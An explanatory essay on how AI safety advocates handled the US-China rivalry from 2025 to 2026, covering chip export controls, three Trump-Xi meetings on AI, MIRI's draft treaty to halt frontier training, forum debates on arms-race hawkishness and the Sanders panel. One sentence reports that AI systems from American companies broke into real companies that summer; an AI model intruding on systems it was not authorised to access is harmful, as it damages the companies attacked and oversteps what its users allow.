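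China has also retaliated against American controls. By May 2025 it had banned exports of some critical minerals and rare earths, according to the Cairo Review. The United States widened its export rules again that September, and China responded with trade restrictions that many in Washington considered a disproportionate escalation, according to Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*.

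Chinese experts outside the government have objected too. Xiao (2026), a Tsinghua University scholar, wrote in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that Washington increasingly sees Chinese AI as a security matter, whether or not the evidence fully supports that view. Xiao warned that security barriers could stifle AI development worldwide. An engineer's rebuttal of Amodei's case for the controls was widely shared and praised in China, according to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*.

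American rhetoric may also have weakened Chinese advocates of guardrails. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on the cover. Three days later, China released a plan for global AI governance that proposed working through the United Nations. A Chinese official who wanted to slow down for safety could hardly point to American restraint. Webster doubted that anyone outside the United States had the leverage to regulate American companies, and said people worried about existential risk couldn't contain that risk if the Americans let the technology loose.

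But Webster didn't report that Chinese advocates had lost an argument because of the American plan. He found China's own plan fairly vague and said it committed Beijing to nothing specific. China already had much stricter rules for AI products than the United States. Lawfare describes a filing system in which developers must document their training data and pass tests covering 31 kinds of risk. Many of the rules are about censorship, though, and Webster saw nothing in any of them that seriously addressed superintelligence.

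### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. The table sets their talks on AI beside what Washington was doing about chips.

| Month | Chip controls | Talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | H200 sales possible case by case | Guardrails discussed in Beijing, nothing signed |
| September | Three chip bills waiting in the Senate | AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in Washington |
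| November | New limits on remote access, three days before the meeting | Human involvement in military decisions agreed in Shenzhen |

The three meetings count against the strongest version of the charge, which is that controls made talks impossible. The two sides agreed on more as the restrictions grew tighter. They signed nothing on AI at the May meeting, even though Washington had loosened its rules in January, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. However, three meetings are far too few to show that tighter controls helped.

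The September agreement was modest. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two countries would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses the term "AI".

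CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. Analysts still thought the new working groups were important because they could keep disputes from escalating.

In November, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described hand-holding and a brief hug. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also discussed superintelligence, without explaining what it meant.

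Even if both countries keep that promise, a developer in either one could still train a dangerous model. An agreement to prevent that would have to limit what companies build and let each country check on the other. China would have to trust American inspectors, or at least American tracking technology, and its anger over chips could matter much more than it did in Shenzhen.

Bessent worked on both containment and engagement. He had pushed for the incident channel before the September summit. In the interview about Shenzhen, he also said American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The same institutions may therefore be able to pursue both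 policies, at least while the agreements require only small concessions.

### Did the controls give Washington leverage?

Some supporters of chip controls see them as leverage. China still wants American chips. Chinese developers train their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware in other countries, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). The H200 provides less leverage because, according to Bessent, China had ordered few of them while it built up its own industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argues that controls on chips and other hardware won't by themselves keep China from developing advanced AI, which also limits what Beijing would give up to have them lifted.

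Washington can use this leverage only if it is willing to sell the chips in return for something. Most China hawks are not willing, and the bills that the safety groups endorsed would make such a sale harder. The AI OVERWATCH Act, for example, would bar Trump for 18 months from offering Xi Blackwell chips, even in exchange for a serious agreement on AI safety. A group that wants to use the controls as leverage for a safety deal should therefore want the president to have more freedom than these bills allow.

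When American officials have reportedly used chips as leverage, they were negotiating over trade, as in the 2025 tariff talks. The official Chinese list of what the leaders agreed to in September doesn't mention chips, so there is no public sign that Washington traded them for the AI dialogue.

The controls probably made little difference to the talks so far. Both leaders had other reasons to get along, including a trade truce that expires on January 10, 2027. AI systems from American companies had broken into real companies that summer, and Chinese models were catching up, so both governments had more to worry about. But nobody outside the talks knows what Chinese negotiators asked for, or whether Xi would have agreed to more without the controls. Bessent said the spying allegations around Nvidia didn't come up in Shenzhen, but AsiaOne's report doesn't say whether the chip bills did.

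The safety groups are responsible for even less of any harm, because Beijing had resented the controls since 2022 and none of the three bills was law when Trump and Xi met. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, around the time Congress may pass the defense bill. If China then cancels a session on AI and blames the bills, the critics will have an example of harm to cooperation, which they have lacked so far.

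## What did safety advocates who rejected the China argument do?

Some safety advocates refused to argue that America had to beat China to advanced AI, and wanted both countries to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades. In 2024 it described its objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. PauseAI, a group that organizes protests, wants a pause. Astral Codex Ten quotes the group's answer to people who ask about China, which is that a treaty should impose the pause and China should sign it.

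Rejecting the race doesn't require rejecting chip controls. MIRI wants strict ones, but it would have China help enforce them.

### Chip controls as part of a treaty

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers compared several possible futures, including one in which the United States takes control of AI development worldwide. They considered the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in all but one, in which governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI work and then use it.

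That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out MIRI's draft treaty for such a halt. The United States and China would lead it, and each could independently check the other's compliance. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have required tests from 10^26 operations, a hundred times the treaty's upper limit.

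Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at half its top 8-bit speed, could reach the lower limit of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24.

The treaty would also restrict research. The MIRI team says it regrets this, but limits on computing power alone would stop working if models kept requiring less of it. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over four years.

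Treaty members would use export controls on chips and chipmaking machines mainly against countries that did not join. The bills that ARI endorsed direct such controls at China.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead. They think that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that even a pause by both countries would fail within a couple of years unless they enforced it on everyone else. They say the halt might have to last decades, and they concede that no government is ready to sign.

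MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a running list of encouraging statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures, meant to show that China might be willing to cooperate. It includes Xi Jinping's July warning about loss of control. The list is a useful answer to people who say China would never discuss the subject. But MIRI chose the statements because they were encouraging, and agreeing to "a consensus-based global governance framework" is much easier than letting inspectors into a data center.

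### Would controls now help get a treaty later?

Some people who want a pause also support the existing chip controls. One of them, who works on export control policy, argued in a forum exchange that China has no reason to accept a pause if it can race on equal terms. This person wrote that countries disarm as part of a treaty, not before the negotiations.

alesziegler argued that China would no more accept a subordinate position in AI than the United States would. He also thought export controls weakened the incentive to avoid aggression, because a country gains less from avoiding it if America denies it important technology even when it isn't an international pariah. Another forum participant thought the controls were hard to justify unless one believed an arms race was coming anyway.

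The argument from leverage has the weakness already described, that most hawks would not give up the controls in exchange for a treaty.

One advocate of rules for American developers answered the China argument more simply, writing that moderate rules might slightly inconvenience American strategy but were worth it to avoid a large risk of catastrophe. The advocate added that anyone who wanted to maximize American influence could fix the visa system, settle on a stable tariff policy or give BIS more money to pursue smugglers. Advocates could therefore favor better enforcement of chip controls without requiring every AI law to protect the American lead.

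### Complaints from inside the movement

In August 2023, before ARI existed, an AI safety researcher wrote to the Center for AI Safety about its newsletter and later published the message. The newsletter had said that the United States and China had been competing for chips for years, and that China had tried to keep its access through smuggling and other means.

The researcher, who otherwise admired the newsletter, asked who "China" was in that sentence. Companies and people had smuggled chips, bought ones just under the legal limit or invested in Chinese factories, and nobody had shown that they were following one plan. Companies also competed for chips within each country. Google cared much more about how many chips Microsoft got than how many Alibaba got. The researcher feared that careless wording would encourage an us-against-them mentality and make people overlook agreements that could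 benefit both countries.

The message was a little harsh, as its writer later admitted, but the point about wording was fair. The center's lobbying arm went on to use the same shorthand, writing of chips "diverted to the PRC". Export rules apply to whole countries, so a group that lobbies for them can hardly avoid some of this shorthand, but it is harder to excuse in a newsletter that explains AI to the public.

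A bigger argument started in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its members told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. A freelance journalist found nothing in the commission's 793-page report to support this. The report mentioned AGI only a few times, always to recommend that America build it. It also wrongly described OpenAI as a model and referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

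The journalist compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens. A reader objected that the journalist relied partly on a Chinese plan from 2017, which is weak evidence of what Beijing wants now, and that errors about product names don't make the commission wrong about AGI. The journalist replied that the commission's failure to find evidence was itself a reason to doubt the claim. I think that's right up to a point. The commission had every reason to print good evidence if it had any, but a secret program might not leave much to find.

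### How many advocates had wanted to beat China?

The commission's report upset many effective altruists, who wondered if their own movement was partly to blame. They argued about it on *Ben_West's Quick takes*, Ben West's page of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. West wrote that he used to find it a bit silly to worry that discussing powerful AI might trigger an arms race, because he thought defense officials weren't going to listen to "random internet charity nerds". He said Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had changed his mind.

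Jan Kulveit thought the harm from Aschenbrenner's essays might outweigh all the good that effective altruism had done. David Mathers asked how anyone knew that the essays had influenced the commission, whose report doesn't name Aschenbrenner. Michael Dickens looked through the witness list and found only one organization close to the movement, CSET. Two of its people had testified, and on a quick reading neither seemed clearly for or against a race.

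Dickens believed that nearly all effective altruists working on AI safety opposed arms races. A commenter called Habryka doubted this. He had heard that many policy people close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish for years, but he stressed that this was mostly rumor and gave it about a 50% chance of being true. He asked the people concerned to explain their views. He suspected that advocates became more hawkish after moving to Washington, where seeming friendly to China is a disadvantage.

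Another commenter, Dicentra, remembered nearly the opposite, that CSET had calmed officials by showing that Chinese AI was less advanced than they thought, though its work on export controls was harder to classify. AGB recalled that wanting to beat China was the mainstream view among effective altruists just before ChatGPT came out, and quoted an August 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay that treated China as the biggest obstacle to slowing AI down. West's experience was different, perhaps because he knew more pessimists.

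The exchange doesn't establish how many advocates favored beating China, because nobody in it had a survey. Dickens argued that pushing for a race was wrong even if there was only a 5% chance that AI would be hard to control. Habryka answered that many policy people considered an AI loyal to the Chinese government about as bad as one that nobody controls. They would therefore accept a 5% risk to prevent a Chinese victory that was more than 5% likely.

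The comparison depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. If it would be only a tenth as bad as losing control of AI, racing would justify the same 5% risk only if it removed a more than 50% chance of a Chinese victory. Dickens thought a Chinese victory would be far less bad than losing control, since the Chinese government presumably wants people to exist and have mostly good lives. Habryka agreed with him, but said the other view was common among effective altruists in AI policy.

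### The Sanders panel

In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont met MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in Berkeley. On April 29 he brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol to discuss the danger AI poses to human survival. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026) lists the speakers as its dean, Xue Lan; Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance; David Krueger of the University of Montreal; and Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who founded the Future of Life Institute.

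Xue asked the audience to stop describing AI as a race between two countries. He accepted that the rivalry was real but wanted "safe zones" where scientists could work together on safety, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Tegmark said China was no reason to keep chatbots that harm young people legal. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. The article described Sanders as the only prominent politician then calling for serious international cooperation on the risk.

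Critics began attacking Sanders's event with US and Chinese scientists before it took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also objected. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Stoll's Daily Wire article, *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, described the guests as closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

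Xue and Zeng did have links to the state. Xue chairs an expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, and Zeng is connected to it, according to Fox News. But a Chinese scientist with no official connections would be little help to anyone trying to influence Beijing.

Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called Senator Sanders a threat to national security in a television interview for holding a meeting about the risk of extinction from AI, according to a summary by Particle News. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose parent organization is best known for warning about that risk, commended Crawford and other lawmakers when it endorsed the Chip Security Act. The Action Fund isn't responsible for what Crawford says on television, but his support for chip controls clearly hadn't made him friendlier to talks about AI risk.

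Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI took a different view from Sanders, telling Axios that America should talk to China "from a position of strength" and that the Chinese Communist Party was obviously an adversary. The administration did not oppose talks for long. On May 11, just before Trump met Xi in Beijing, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* welcomed the plan to discuss AI and asked the leaders to let scientists agree on "redlines" for dangerous behavior by AI systems.

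In September, Bessent was still saying that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). By early October, he was saying that the United States would propose an AI incident warning system to China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The panel probably didn't cause any of this, since Sanders said at the event that AI safety already seemed to be on the agenda for the Beijing summit.

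### Campaigning on jobs, children and corporate power

The dissenters also tried to win over the public, which safety advocates had mostly ignored for years. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Soares spoke at the protest.

Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for Humans First, told Transformer that a message about extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. He wanted to campaign on jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He regards these as symptoms of the problem that worries safety advocates, which is that a few unaccountable people are building something very powerful. Tegmark had joked about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition". By September, Sanders and Bannon both thought Washington was moving too slowly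 to restrain AI, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026).

Anton Leicht, who had earlier warned safety advocates about borrowing the language of national security, didn't like this plan either. He feared that a movement covering many issues would drop extinction risk to please its new members. He thought safety advocates' best assets were their credibility as experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both.

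Some evidence supports his first worry. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. State lawmakers have been introducing restrictions on data centers at a record pace, but they are responding to complaints about electricity bills, water and noise. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro ordered developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs, the environment and jobs. These commitments may slow construction, but they don't require companies to test their models.

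His second worry is harder to judge. On April 10 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. The Center for AI Safety hired a video producer, John Sherman, to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words. Transformer counters that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect, and that organizing gives angry people something better to do.

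### Did either strategy work better?

| | Groups that campaigned with China hawks | Advocates who rejected the race |
|---|---|---|
| Federal laws | Three chip bills close to passing, with no duties to test models | None |
| Lawmakers | Many, but mostly hawks already | Sanders, already a critic of big technology companies |
| Public attention | Limited until the Nvidia scandal | Much higher by the fall of 2026, mostly for other reasons |
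| Attacks | Nvidia called them doomers | Opponents linked them to the Chinese Communist Party |

State safety laws for frontier developers didn't depend on the China argument, but that alone doesn't show that the advocates of a global halt deserve credit for them.

Sanders is a better example of the safety movement's influence than anyone the chip campaign can name. He has adopted its central fear, that AI could escape human control, citing AI scientists' warnings. No Republican sponsor of the chip bills has done that. But Sanders had distrusted billionaires throughout his career, so regulating AI companies was not a big step for him. He planned a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on September 16 with Tegmark, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. A Republican who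 left the briefing wanting rules for developers would be stronger evidence of the movement's influence.

Public attention grew for reasons that had little to do with either strategy. MIRI itself cites Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls by AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a slowdown, and a series of accidents with AI systems. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) described AI's dangers as a burning issue in the midterm elections by mid-September. Trump responded by attacking Dario Amodei and other executives who wanted regulation, even though Amodei had spent years arguing that America must stay ahead of China.

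The comparison is also weak evidence because the two sides wanted different things. Congress can order the Commerce Department to track chips in a single bill, while a worldwide halt needs the consent of at least two governments that distrust each other. MIRI's failure to get a treaty in two years is therefore little evidence of whether its argument persuades people. The two sides' funding is hard to compare too, because groups such as Public First Action raise money for chip controls and oversight together.

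Some people, such as Steinhauser, also appear on both sides. Each strategy may have made the other easier. ARI's requests look mild to a senator who has just heard someone ask for a worldwide halt. The strategies may also have hindered each other, because every statement that America must lead makes it easier to call Sanders naive or worse.

They could help each other most on chip tracking. MIRI's treaty would need a list of the world's AI chips, and the Chip Security Act could start one. But that list would leave out chips inside the United States, which China would surely want to count first.
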